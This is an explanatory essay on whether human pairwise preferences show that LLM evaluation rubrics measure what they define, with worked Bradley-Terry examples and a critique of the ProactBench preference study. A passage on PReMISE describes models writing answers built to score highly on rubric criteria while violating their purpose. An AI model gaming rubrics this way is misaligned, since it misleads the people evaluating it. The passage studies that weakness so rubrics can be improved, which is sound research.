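# Whether human pairwise preferences measure what rubrics define

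## What rubrics and pairwise preferences are

Essays, legal memos and chatbot replies have no single correct form. Assessors commonly judge them either by scoring each answer against a rubric, which is a written set of criteria, or by collecting pairwise preferences, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Both methods have long histories in educational and psychological testing, and both are now standard in evaluating and training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

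Researchers who write a rubric often cite pairwise preferences as evidence for it. They argue that if people choose the answers that score well, the rubric must capture something real, or at least something people value. How far that inference holds depends on what each method records.

### Scoring with a rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, written so that a grader can check each one independently. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict, while an analytic rubric gives separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no statements, so the grader decides only whether an answer meets each one, not how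 well.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with yes-or-no criteria. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), finance and law professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion has a nonzero whole-number weight from −10 to +10, positive for things a good answer does and negative for faults. In a task about keeping a bank's liquidity above the legal minimum during a market shock, an answer earns 10 points for stating the liquidity ratio's formula correctly and 7 for naming at least two ways to adjust the timing of payments. A grader, in practice another language model, marks each criterion as present or absent. The score is the total weight of the criteria marked present, divided by the total of all the positive weights.

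Some benchmarks allow a middle grade. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether chatbots act on needs the user has only implied, gives 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a partial pass and 0 for a fail.

In an invented example, a traveller with a 9:40 train wants to know the latest bus that will reach the station in time. The journey takes 35 minutes, and buses leave at 8:30, 8:50 and 9:10. A short answer gives the 8:50 bus and its 9:25 arrival time, and includes the fact that the 9:10 would arrive too late, at 9:45. A long answer gives the same bus and arrival time but doesn't mention the 9:10. It also includes advice, under several headings, on checking the platform, buying a ticket in advance and coping with a late bus.

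| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the 8:50 bus | +5 | yes | yes |
| Gives its arrival time | +3 | yes | yes |
| Explains that the 9:10 arrives too late | +2 | yes | no |
| Adds advice the traveller did not ask for | −3 | no | yes |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

The short answer wins easily, partly because the rubric's author decided to treat unrequested advice as a fault and deduct three points for it. Another author might have awarded three points for the same advice, and the long answer would then have won 11 to 10. A rubric's author defines what "good" means by choosing the criteria and their weights.

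### Collecting a pairwise preference

The best-known source of pairwise preferences for language models is Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena reveals the names after the vote and counts only votes cast while the names were hidden towards its rankings, so that a company's reputation doesn't influence the choice. Careful studies also randomize which answer appears on the left, so that a rater who tends to pick the left one adds noise to the result but doesn't bias it.

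Practice varies more on ties. LMArena lets voters call a tie or reject both answers as not good enough. NVIDIA's similar tool for comparing models offers five options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Raters can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the match. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of practising lawyers, allowed no ties. Its instructions told the lawyers to follow a slight preference "even if it feels like a coin toss", because a forced choice gets some information from every vote.

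Whether raters can call a tie affects how to read the result. A win rate is the share of non-tied comparisons in which one kind of answer is chosen. If raters prefer answer A in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer answer B in 10, and call the other 50 a tie, A's win rate is 80%. It would also be 80% if they chose A 80 times and B 20 times with no ties, even though half of the votes in the first case expressed no preference. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the usual assumption that a tie means the two models are equally good, since it may only mean that the question was easy.

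Pairwise comparisons also differ in how the question is worded. In an older help page, *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress*, LMArena told visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". In the current one, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, Arena invites them to vote for the one they prefer. When Yang and colleagues used language models as judges, they asked in one prompt which answer "better satisfies the task", and in another which showed "stronger legal work product", with a warning not to reward verbosity by itself. These questions can lead to different choices. A lawyer in a hurry might find that the sketchier of two memos fits her needs but still think the other is stronger work.

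### From choices to scores

A pile of votes becomes a set of scores through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as a pulls away from b.

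The formula can also be used to calculate the gap in strength from an observed win rate. If raters choose A over B 80% of the time, then 1 + exp(−(a − b)) is 1/0.8, or 1.25. So exp(−(a − b)) is 0.25, and a − b is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The gap always equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so it is quicker to take the logarithm of 80/20, which is 4.

Only the differences between strengths matter, because adding the same amount to every strength changes no probability. Analysts therefore set the zero point by convention. Yang and colleagues, for example, make the strengths sum to zero. With many competitors, a computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the votes. LMSYS (2024), the group that created Chatbot Arena, described doing this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

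Public leaderboards usually convert the numbers to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 and an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 241 points. The leading models are much closer together. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese outlet's weekly summary of the Arena rankings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall in late November 2026 with 1527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. On the usual scaling, a seven-point gap means that voters with a preference would choose the leader about 51% of the time.

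The model makes the strong assumption that one number per competitor is enough. If A beats B at 4 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, the odds multiply, and A should beat C at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. Real raters may not behave this way. They might choose A over B for its accuracy and C over A for its warmth. Even where the model fits well, a gap of 1.39 between two scores doesn't show why raters voted as they did. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a pairwise comparison "collapses all evaluation criteria into a single comparison".

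### Construct, reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a construct is the quality a measurement is supposed to capture, such as helpfulness. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements or different raters give the same result. Validity is how well the measurement reflects the construct rather than something else.

If twenty people compared the two answers about the bus, eighteen might choose the long one. That preference is reliable if another twenty would vote in much the same way, but its validity depends on the construct. If the construct is "answers the question and stops", as the rubric's penalty implies, the votes favour the wrong answer. If it is "leaves a nervous traveller well prepared", the votes may be a better guide than the rubric, and the penalty is the mistake. The eighteen may also have skimmed both answers and picked the one that looked like more work.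 An answer's surface features are its length, formatting, fluency and confident tone, considered apart from what it says. A preference for them can look exactly like a preference for substance, and the tally is eighteen to two in all three cases.

Rubric scores are open to the same doubt. Two graders could both give the short answer 1.0 and the long one 0.5 every time, even if the rubric misdescribes what travellers find helpful. Researchers often report grader agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each score. When Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts mark the same answers against the same criteria, the average kappa was 0.589. That is respectable for open-ended professional work, but it measures only reliability. Yang and colleagues point out that, with both rubrics and pairwise preferences,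 raters can agree closely because they have converged on surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

### Where each method is in use

Pairwise preferences are used for public chatbot leaderboards and much of chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would pick. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The chatbot can therefore learn to reproduce whatever swayed the raters, good or bad.

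Rubrics have become common in professional benchmarks, where the builders want to know why an answer failed. Akyürek and colleagues object that preference rankings produce noisy, subjective results that are hard to interpret and lack expert grounding. But the field has not settled on one method. GDPval, which covers professional tasks in many occupations, uses pairwise comparison, and Yang and colleagues observe that benchmark builders rarely explain why they chose one method over the other.

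Developers now also train models on rubrics, using the rubric score as the reward. Xie and colleagues raised a model's average rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643 this way. Because the training optimized that score, the increase alone does not show that readers would find the new answers better.

This is much of the reason benchmark authors run preference studies. A sceptic can object that a high score only means agreement with the rubric writer's taste. Harfi and colleagues answer this objection by citing a pairwise study as evidence that the behaviour they score is "not a designer's preference". *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cites several benchmarks whose rubric scores correlate well with human judgments as further support for adopting rubrics.

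Some researchers use human preferences to test rubrics. *RubricBench* (2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human choice and an expert rubric. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics automatically, scores both answers in each pair under a generated rubric and checks whether the answer the human preferred scores higher. This test treats the human choice as correct. That is risky, and evidently for this reason *RubricBench* gives priority to pairs in which cues such as verbosity and formatting contradict the actual quality of the answers.

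### Three claims that get confused

When authors write that humans have "validated" a rubric, they may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

Agreement between graders who mark the same answers, such as the kappa of 0.589 above, is evidence that people can apply a rubric consistently. Expert approval of the criteria is also useful. Independent experts who reviewed the criteria in *PRBench* accepted 93.9% of them as well made, accurate and relevant. Neither check involves choosing between two answers, and a rubric could do well on both while readers dislike the answers it scores highly.

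Another claim is that people like answers that satisfy the rubric. The evidence for this is how often high-scoring answers win against low-scoring ones. That win rate is useful to know, particularly for a company deciding what its chatbot should do, but it can be high for reasons that aren't in the rubric. If answers that meet more criteria also tend to be longer, raters who just like long answers will produce a high win rate.

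The strongest claim is that people's choices measure what the rubric defines. This requires the choices to depend on the construct itself, not on another property that happened to accompany it in the answers people saw. The eighteen votes for the long bus answer would measure helpfulness only if the voters would have chosen the short answer had it been more helpful, however brief and plain it looked.

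## What must hold for a preference to measure a rubric's construct

Psychologists faced this problem long before people ranked chatbots. A teacher's rating of a pupil's intelligence may reflect the pupil's intelligence or a pleasant voice, and we can't tell which from the rating alone. The methods psychologists devised to tell such cases apart also work for pairwise preferences.

### What a measure omits and what it lets in

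Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a measure can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure omits part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. One of Messick's examples is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so that poor readers who know the subject score too low. People who spot unintended clues in a test's format score too high.

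Rubrics and votes can each underrepresent the construct or add irrelevant variance. The rubric for the bus question has no criterion for naming the stop, so it underrepresents helpfulness if the traveller doesn't know where to wait. A rater who never checks the timetable can't reward an answer for naming the right bus, so the vote doesn't reflect accuracy. If raters judge answers by their length, length adds irrelevant variance to the votes.

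Messick defines this irrelevant variance as reliable. Random errors such as misclicks average out over enough votes, but a taste for long answers shared by most raters does not, and collecting more votes only measures it more precisely.

Researchers have to argue for what counts as irrelevant to a construct, and Messick admits that the issue is "tricky and contentious". He notes that skill in explaining mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Length is similarly hard to classify, because the extra sentences in a proactive answer may be padding or may be what makes it proactive. A researcher who calls length irrelevant has therefore already taken a view of what the construct includes.

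### Agreement between different methods

Citing votes in support of a rubric relies on what Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called convergent evidence, which means that two different ways of measuring the same quality give similar results. They put reliability and validity on a single continuum, where agreement is stronger evidence of validity, rather than just reliability, the more the methods differ. Agreement between two panels voting on the same pairs is near the reliability end. Agreement between experts marking criteria and ordinary users voting without seeing the rubric is nearer the validity end. If one language model both marks the criteria and picks the winners, the agreement is much weaker evidence of validity, because a bias towards polished prose would affect both results.

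Even quite separate methods can agree for the wrong reason. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from web search, where a relevance score may match what people click because both depend on whether the search terms appear in the page's title. The two can then agree even if neither tracks relevance.

This is why Campbell and Fiske also asked for discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure agrees more closely with other measures of its own construct than with measures of something else. They reanalysed data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same two traits. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated with each other at 0.74, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Their ratings correlated with the test's measure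 of the same trait at only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. A halo effect, in which a general liking for a classmate raises the ratings of both traits, could produce this pattern.

Chatbot answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose researchers score a set of answers for proactivity and fluency, once with a rubric for each quality and once by asking raters to vote on that quality alone. The correlations below are invented.

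| | Proactivity rubric | Fluency rubric | Proactivity votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency rubric | 0.30 | | |
| Proactivity votes | 0.50 | 0.55 | |
| Fluency votes | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The proactivity votes correlate slightly more with the fluency rubric (0.55) than with the proactivity rubric (0.50), and they nearly duplicate the fluency votes. Raters who thought they were judging proactivity were mostly responding to good prose. A study that reported only the correlation between the proactivity rubric and the proactivity votes would give the 0.50, which looks encouraging by itself, and omit the figures that undermine it. Campbell and Fiske complained that such partial reporting was common in the research of their day and tended to hide how poor the measures were.

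### The construct has to cause the choice

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that no correlation is enough to make a test valid. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. For votes to measure proactivity, the second condition requires that making an answer more proactive, with nothing else changed, leads more raters to choose it. A strong correlation between rubric scores and win rates doesn't meet that condition.

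The causal view is narrower than Messick's, which also covers the consequences of using a score. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues follow Borsboom in limiting validity to measurement. The narrower view suits the question here because a company may have good reason to copy whatever wins votes, whether or not the votes measure proactivity.

Researchers can test for causation by building pairs with a known difference. Thomas and colleagues recommend spoiling one of two similar outputs, such as by adding factual errors or removing sources, and checking whether the evaluation ranks the intact one higher. This method also shows how large a flaw must be before the evaluation detects it. But they warn that for subjective qualities, the person who builds the pair may be wrong about which version is better.

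The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to apply to a rubric. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* contrasts what measurement theorists call reflective and formative models of how a construct relates to its indicators. In a reflective model, the construct causes the indicators, as an infection causes a fever and a cough. In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct. Most rubrics look formative. Naming the 8:50 bus is part of what makes an answer helpful, not a result of its helpfulness. There may be no single attribute of helpfulness behind the four criteria that could cause anyone's vote. It makes more sense to apply Borsboom's condition to the criteria themselves. Meeting each one should sway the choice, roughly in proportion to its weight.

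### A model of the choice

The Bradley-Terry model makes the argument exact. The gap in strength between two answers, which equals the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds for short), can be split into parts:

ln[P(B) / P(A)] = c × (difference in the construct) + l × (difference in length) + other terms

P(B) and P(A) are the chances that the rater chooses B or A, and each difference is B's value minus A's. c measures how strongly the construct affects the choice, and l does the same for length. The other terms cover formatting, tone, accuracy and anything else that matters to raters. Votes measure the construct only if c is clearly above zero and the other effects, including length, are small or cancel out across the pairs.

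Suppose the construct is proactivity. In every pair B is more proactive than A and also longer, always by about the same amounts, so both differences can be set to 1. Leave the other terms at zero. B wins 80% of the votes, a gap of 1.39. The study has therefore established that

c + l = 1.39

and nothing more. Perhaps c is 1.39 and l is zero, and raters care only about proactivity. Perhaps c is zero and l is 1.39, in which case B would win just half the time against an equally long rival. It is even possible that c is −0.5 and l is 1.89. Raters would then dislike proactivity, and B would win only 38% of votes at equal length, but its extra length more than makes up for it. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More votes on pairs of the same kind would pin down the sum to more decimal places without saying how to divide it.

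A second kind of pair can separate the effect of proactivity (c) from the effect of length (l). Suppose the researcher adds pairs in which the more proactive answer is shorter by the same margin. Length now counts against that answer, so its log-odds of winning are c − l. If it wins 50% of these votes, c and l are equal, and each is half the log-odds of the original 80% result, or 0.69. With no difference in length, only c would remain, and B would win 67% of the time (odds of 2 to 1). Proactivity does matter to these raters, but it would not have produced the 80% by itself.

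The next table keeps the original 80% and varies the result for the reversed pairs.

| Proactive answer's win rate when shorter | c | l | Its win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 20% | 0 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 10% | −0.41 | 1.79 | 40% |

All five rows fit the same main result, so a researcher who ran only the first set of pairs could not tell which row describes the raters.

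The estimate depends on the size of the length differences. Suppose the proactive answers were 200 words longer in the original pairs but only 50 words shorter in the reversed ones. If l is the effect of each extra 100 words, the equations become c + 2l = 1.39 and c − 0.5l = 0. Then c is only 0.28, and the win rate at equal length falls from 67% to 57%. Treating the two differences as equal in size would have overstated the preference for proactive answers.

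Reversing the length also does not control for other features that accompany the construct. If the proactive answers used headings in both sets of pairs, the 0.69 would be the effect of proactivity plus the effect of headings. The model also adds the effects together, which would be wrong if raters welcomed initiative in a short answer but found it tiresome in a long one. No single c would then describe them.

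### What a vote does not record

A rubric contains several criteria, and c combines them into one number. Raters may weight those criteria differently. On the bus question, they might reward an answer for naming the right bus, ignore the explanation about the 9:10, and welcome the unrequested advice for which the rubric deducts three points. A study can detect the disagreement over advice only if some of its pairs differ on that criterion. If every pair differed only in whether the answer named the right bus, votes and rubric scores would agree perfectly, and no one would discover that the raters reject the penalty.

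Xie and colleagues point out that rubric scores can generate a preference, since anyone who has both totals can see which is higher. But the scores can't be recovered from the preference. Each answer can meet or miss the four bus criteria in 16 ways, which gives 256 combinations for two answers, and B has the higher total in 112 of them. Even if the rater applied the rubric perfectly, a vote for B doesn't show which of those 112 combinations occurred. It also doesn't show whether B was good, because an answer that meets one minor criterion beats an answer that meets none.

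Two markers can pick the same winner while disagreeing about what it did right. In a check by Xie and colleagues, people re-marked 100 answers that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had already graded. The two sets of marks agreed on 90.9% of the criteria by weight, but they produced the same winner in 96% of the 50 pairs. The dataset includes answers built to score very high or very low, which probably made the winners easier to pick than they would be between two competent answers.

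Written reasons can recover some of what a vote omits, but they are still the rater's account of the choice, so someone swayed by length without noticing won't mention length.

### When there is no preference to measure

The choice model assumes that the rater has a preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to challenge that assumption for the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

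Some responses express what survey researchers call non-attitudes. People asked about a subject on which they have no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers months apart on several political issues were close to random. A rater who must choose between two equally good replies to "hello" may also be answering without an opinion.

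In other cases people build a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same fact. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, which Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people chose A over B when asked to pick, yet gave B the higher number when asked to rate each option. Some disagreement between rubric scores and votes may therefore arise because one asks for a rating and the other for a choice.

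Raters may also have firm preferences based on different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose six of ten raters choose B because it contains more information, and four choose A because it is easier to act on. The 60% win rate combines judgments of two qualities, but it looks like a mild preference for B on one. Asking the raters again wouldn't expose the problem, because each would make the same choice for the same reason.

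When researchers randomize the order of the answers, pure non-attitudes behave like coin flips and pull the win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of the votes are coin flips and B still wins 80% of all votes, B won 87.5% of the remaining votes. Random voting can hide a preference, but it can't create a large one. Preferences that raters form on the spot can create one, because the same salient feature, such as an answer's length, may push most raters the same way.

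Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such failures in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a scale of up to 100 points. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored the identical reply to the identical prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentage doesn't apply to PRISM ratings as a whole. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of which replies a person could reasonably have feelings about.

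PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Averaging across raters removed most of this instability for two of the pairs, whose mean scores differed by about one point or less. The means for the reactor pair still differed by 14.9 points, a real effect of wording.

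Ghafouri and colleagues sorted raters by how much their scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to how much they varied overall. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases ratings towards permissiveness, so it won't average out.

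That conclusion is open to doubt, because the measure of inconsistency may penalize raters for making careful distinctions. Prompts about privacy range from innocent to alarming, so a careful rater should give them very different scores, but someone who scored every one of them 90 would look more consistent. Such a rater would also tend to give higher harm scores, which might explain part of the 13-point gap. The simulation behind the majority verdicts drew panels of five raters. In panels that small, removing half of the available raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so inconsistency can't account for all of the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

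The figure is even weaker evidence about pairwise choices. The PluriHarms raters judged single prompts, not pairs of answers, and they judged harm, a subject on which people's values differ sharply. They also had to turn an impression into a number. Someone who scores generously in the morning and harshly in the afternoon will look inconsistent on a 100-point scale, though she might pick the same answer from a pair both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that many such choices probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

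The need to check whether votes reflect stable preferences carries over, especially for close pairs. Many raters may have no real preference between two competent answers that differ only in how much initiative they show, but a forced choice still records a vote from them. Showing raters some of the same pairs in a later session, with the answers in the opposite order, would reveal how often they choose the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating items this way adds only 5 to 10% to the cost of data collection.

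### Preference as its own definition of quality

Calling length a contaminant assumes that the rubric defines quality better than the person choosing does, which may not be true. The nervous traveller who picks the long reply needs to catch the train, while the rubric's author has no such need. Thomas and colleagues reserve the name "gold" for judgments by people who know the subject and had the need themselves. By that standard, most rubric authors are third parties guessing what someone else wants.

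People also recognize qualities that they can't describe in advance. The criteria for a letter of condolence might require it to name the dead person, acknowledge the loss and avoid clichés. A letter can meet all of these criteria and still be cold, and a widow who reads two such letters will recognize the warmer one. Adding criteria may not help, because warmth depends on how the sentences work together. A weighted sum of scores can also hide a serious error. A medical answer with nine good points and a lethal dose can score high if the rubric's author didn't foresee the error, while any doctor who noticed the dose would reject the answer. In such cases the rubric underrepresents the construct, in Messick's sense, and the preference measures it more fully.

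Research on rubrics gives this objection some support. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, describe a customer-service answer that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30. A language model judging by a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply may score this answer highly because it reads well. They also had a model write answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose, and a separate model check whether each high-scoring answer violated that purpose. With one set of rubrics, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded, and rewriting the criteria reduced this to 36%. The checking model could often identify a violation that the written criterion had let through, so the purpose of a criterion was easier to recognize than to put into words.

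Roy and colleagues also tested how well rubrics predict human choices. Judges using the most predictive rubrics picked the answer people had preferred about 69% of the time. Some of the other 31% may reflect quality that nobody managed to write down, as a defender of holistic choice could argue, but some of it reflects random choices and choices based on length. The 31% figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

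Defining quality as preference limits how votes can support a rubric. B's 80% win rate no longer needs to be divided into c and l, because people wanted B, and a longer answer may simply have been better for them. But the win rate then gives no reason to credit proactivity. A rubric that predicts votes is useful as a forecast, but wherever it disagrees with the votes, it is wrong by definition. It would be inconsistent to treat choice as the standard when it favours the rubric and as contaminated when it favours length.

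The view also holds only if the right people do the choosing. A hired rater who reads a stranger's prompt doesn't need the answer, and someone with no preference between two answers can't define quality by picking one. Even the person who needs the answer is an authority on only some of its qualities. She knows whether a reply reassured her, but she may be pleased with a bus time that is wrong. Thomas and colleagues observe that users can be satisfied with incorrect answers.

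Proactivity is hard to measure with preferences because its value often appears only after the vote. An answer might warn a traveller that the 9:10 bus arrives after her train has left. If she plans to leave early, she may see the warning as clutter when she votes. If she then oversleeps, it becomes the most useful line in the answer.

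## The proactivity study: answers written to a rubric against ordinary answers

Harfi and colleagues at Boson AI faced this difficulty in ProactBench, published in May 2026. To support their rubrics, they cite a pairwise study in which raters compared a model's ordinary answers with answers the same model wrote after seeing the rubric. The raters chose the answers written with the rubric about 80% of the time.

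### What counts as proactive

Under their definition, an answer is proactive if it addresses a need that the conversation so far implies but does not state. An answer isn't proactive just because it carries out a request well, asks for information the user has already given, or ends with "let me know if you need anything".

Language models wrote the conversations. One of them, the Planner, sets what the user will reveal and when, and another turns that plan into the user's messages. The chatbot receives only the conversation. Harfi and colleagues use "anchor" for a factual detail that the user mentions in passing, and "trigger" for a turn at which they score the reply. The Planner writes the rubric for each trigger before the chatbot replies, so the criteria can't depend on the answer. The 198 dialogues contain 624 triggers of three types.

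An EMERGENT trigger comes in the first three turns and tests whether the chatbot can infer a need from one anchor. In one dialogue, the user asks what belongs in a design review package and mentions that the coordinator is away. A passing answer points out that the absence leaves a gap in responsibility and could delay the schedule. A CRITICAL trigger comes in turns 4 to 7 and requires the chatbot to combine at least two anchors. In one example, a user who mentioned a two-night trip earlier now has ripe tomatoes to use up. A passing answer warns that delicate produce won't last until the user returns.

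A RECOVERY trigger comes in turns 8 to 10, after the user has signalled that the task is finished. An answer passes if it adds something useful for what comes next and ties it to a specific detail from the conversation. A narrower but substantive contribution earns a partial pass. An answer fails if it only exchanges pleasantries, repeats the finished work, invents details or ignores the anchors, and a generic offer of further help always fails. This test is easier to pass than those for the other two trigger types. Under the Planner's instructions, the test is whether the chatbot adds "ANY forward-looking value beyond the literal deliverable".

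In the benchmark's main example, a user has spent several turns preparing an installation that involves a projector. The user writes that the paperwork is final and that the next jobs are to send it tonight and "load the hatchback after work". Qwen3.5-397B failed with a reply that praised the plan, wished the user luck and offered help if anything changed. GPT-5.5 passed with an equipment checklist based on the earlier turns, including the power cable and gaffer tape, and a suggestion to pack the car that night.

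Of the 16 models tested on RECOVERY, 14 passed fewer than 20% of the triggers. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 37.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 2025 Google model used in the preference study, passed 10.5%. Of its failures, 61% were polished sign-offs with no content, and 13% were curt acknowledgements.

### The preference study

For every RECOVERY trigger, Harfi and colleagues already had Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary answer from the original dialogue. They collected a second, rubric-conditioned answer by giving the model the same conversation with that trigger's pass, partial and fail criteria in its instructions. From the 191 resulting pairs, they chose 80 for human raters. The benchmark's judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had already graded the ordinary answers. The 80 pairs included every one whose ordinary answer had passed (23) or partially passed (12), and 45 of the 156 whose ordinary answer had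 failed.

Eight people hired through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, each received 20 pairs of answers. For each pair, they read the conversation and then the two answers side by side, in random order and with nothing to show which was which. They picked one as "more helpful and proactive" or answered "About the same", and wrote a one-sentence reason.

One rater left after six pairs, so the study collected 146 ratings. They covered only 45 of the 80 pairs, and two were ties. In the other 144 ratings, raters chose the rubric-conditioned answer 115 times, a win rate of 79.9% (95% confidence interval 74.1% to 85.5%).

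| Grade of the ordinary answer | Comparisons | Wins for the rubric-conditioned answer | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 80 | 66 | 82.5% | 76.8–88.7% |
| Partial | 27 | 23 | 85.2% | 71.9–100% |
| Pass | 37 | 26 | 70.3% | 55.9–82.8% |
| All | 144 | 115 | 79.9% | 74.1–85.5% |

Ordinary answers that passed make up a larger share of the comparisons than of the 191 triggers. Reweighting the three groups to their true proportions gives 81%, so the sampling barely changes the result.

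The choice of raters affects the result more. One of the eight spent a median of 20 seconds on each pair and preferred the ordinary answer in 16 of 20 cases. Harfi and colleagues had planned before collecting data to recheck the result without any rater whose median was under 60 seconds. The win rate is far from chance with or without this rater, but removing them raises it to 89.5% of 124 comparisons, above the top of the original interval. That interval came from resampling the pairs, so it accounts for chance in which pairs the raters saw but not in which eight people took part.

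### People applying the rubric

A separate study by Harfi and colleagues is more relevant to measurement because its raters used the rubric. They saw the conversation, the anchors, one answer and the criteria for that trigger, and rated the answer a pass, a partial pass or a fail. The sample contained 60 answers from five models, 20 for each type of trigger. After excluding one person, the researchers had 258 ratings from 17 people, with a median time of four minutes per rating.

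Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69 overall, 0.69 for RECOVERY and about 0.60 for the other two types. Alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works with any number of raters. On the 45 answers with at least three ratings, the majority grade matched GPT-5.4's in 29 cases, and only three of the 16 disagreements were between a pass and a fail. Quadratic kappa, which counts a pass-fail disagreement four times as heavily as one between neighbouring grades, was 0.59 overall and 0.79 for RECOVERY. Both kappa figures rest on few answers, and the interval for the overall figure runs from 0.34 to 0.79.

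These results suggest that different people can apply a RECOVERY rubric to an answer and reach similar judgments. That would make the rubric reliable, but it wouldn't show that the rubric measures what it is meant to. A preference study can't establish this agreement because its raters never see the rubric.

The researchers also screened raters partly by the outcome they were measuring. They excluded anyone whose kappa with GPT-5.4 fell below 0.10, reasoning that they were doing no better than chance. This rule would also exclude a careful rater who understood proactivity differently from GPT-5.4. The effect seems small here, because the rule removed one person and raised the kappa for individual ratings only from 0.48 to 0.50.

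Other models agreed less with GPT-5.4. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 graded a set of answers with the same RECOVERY rubrics, their unweighted kappas with GPT-5.4 were 0.37 and 0.17, respectively. The grades used to divide the preference study into three groups are therefore noisy.

No person applied a rubric to the answers in the preference study. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both answers in each pair, and it was not among the five models whose answers people marked in the other human study.

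### Two questions in one

"More helpful and proactive" is what survey designers call a double-barrelled question. Someone who has packed for dozens of installations might find the GPT-5.5 checklist more proactive than a friendly goodbye but less helpful, and the study gave that person no way to say so. Only two of the 146 ratings were ties, so either such conflicts were rare or raters resolved them by favouring one quality. The raters' one-sentence reasons might show which, but Harfi and colleagues don't report their content.

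The wording also told raters to look for initiative and presented it as a virtue, which weakens the conclusion that proactive behaviour is "something humans independently prefer". Harfi and colleagues also conclude that users want this behaviour and do not see it as "nanny-style overreach", but raters had no way to say that an answer had gone too far. Asking raters only which reply they would rather receive would have been a better test of what users want.

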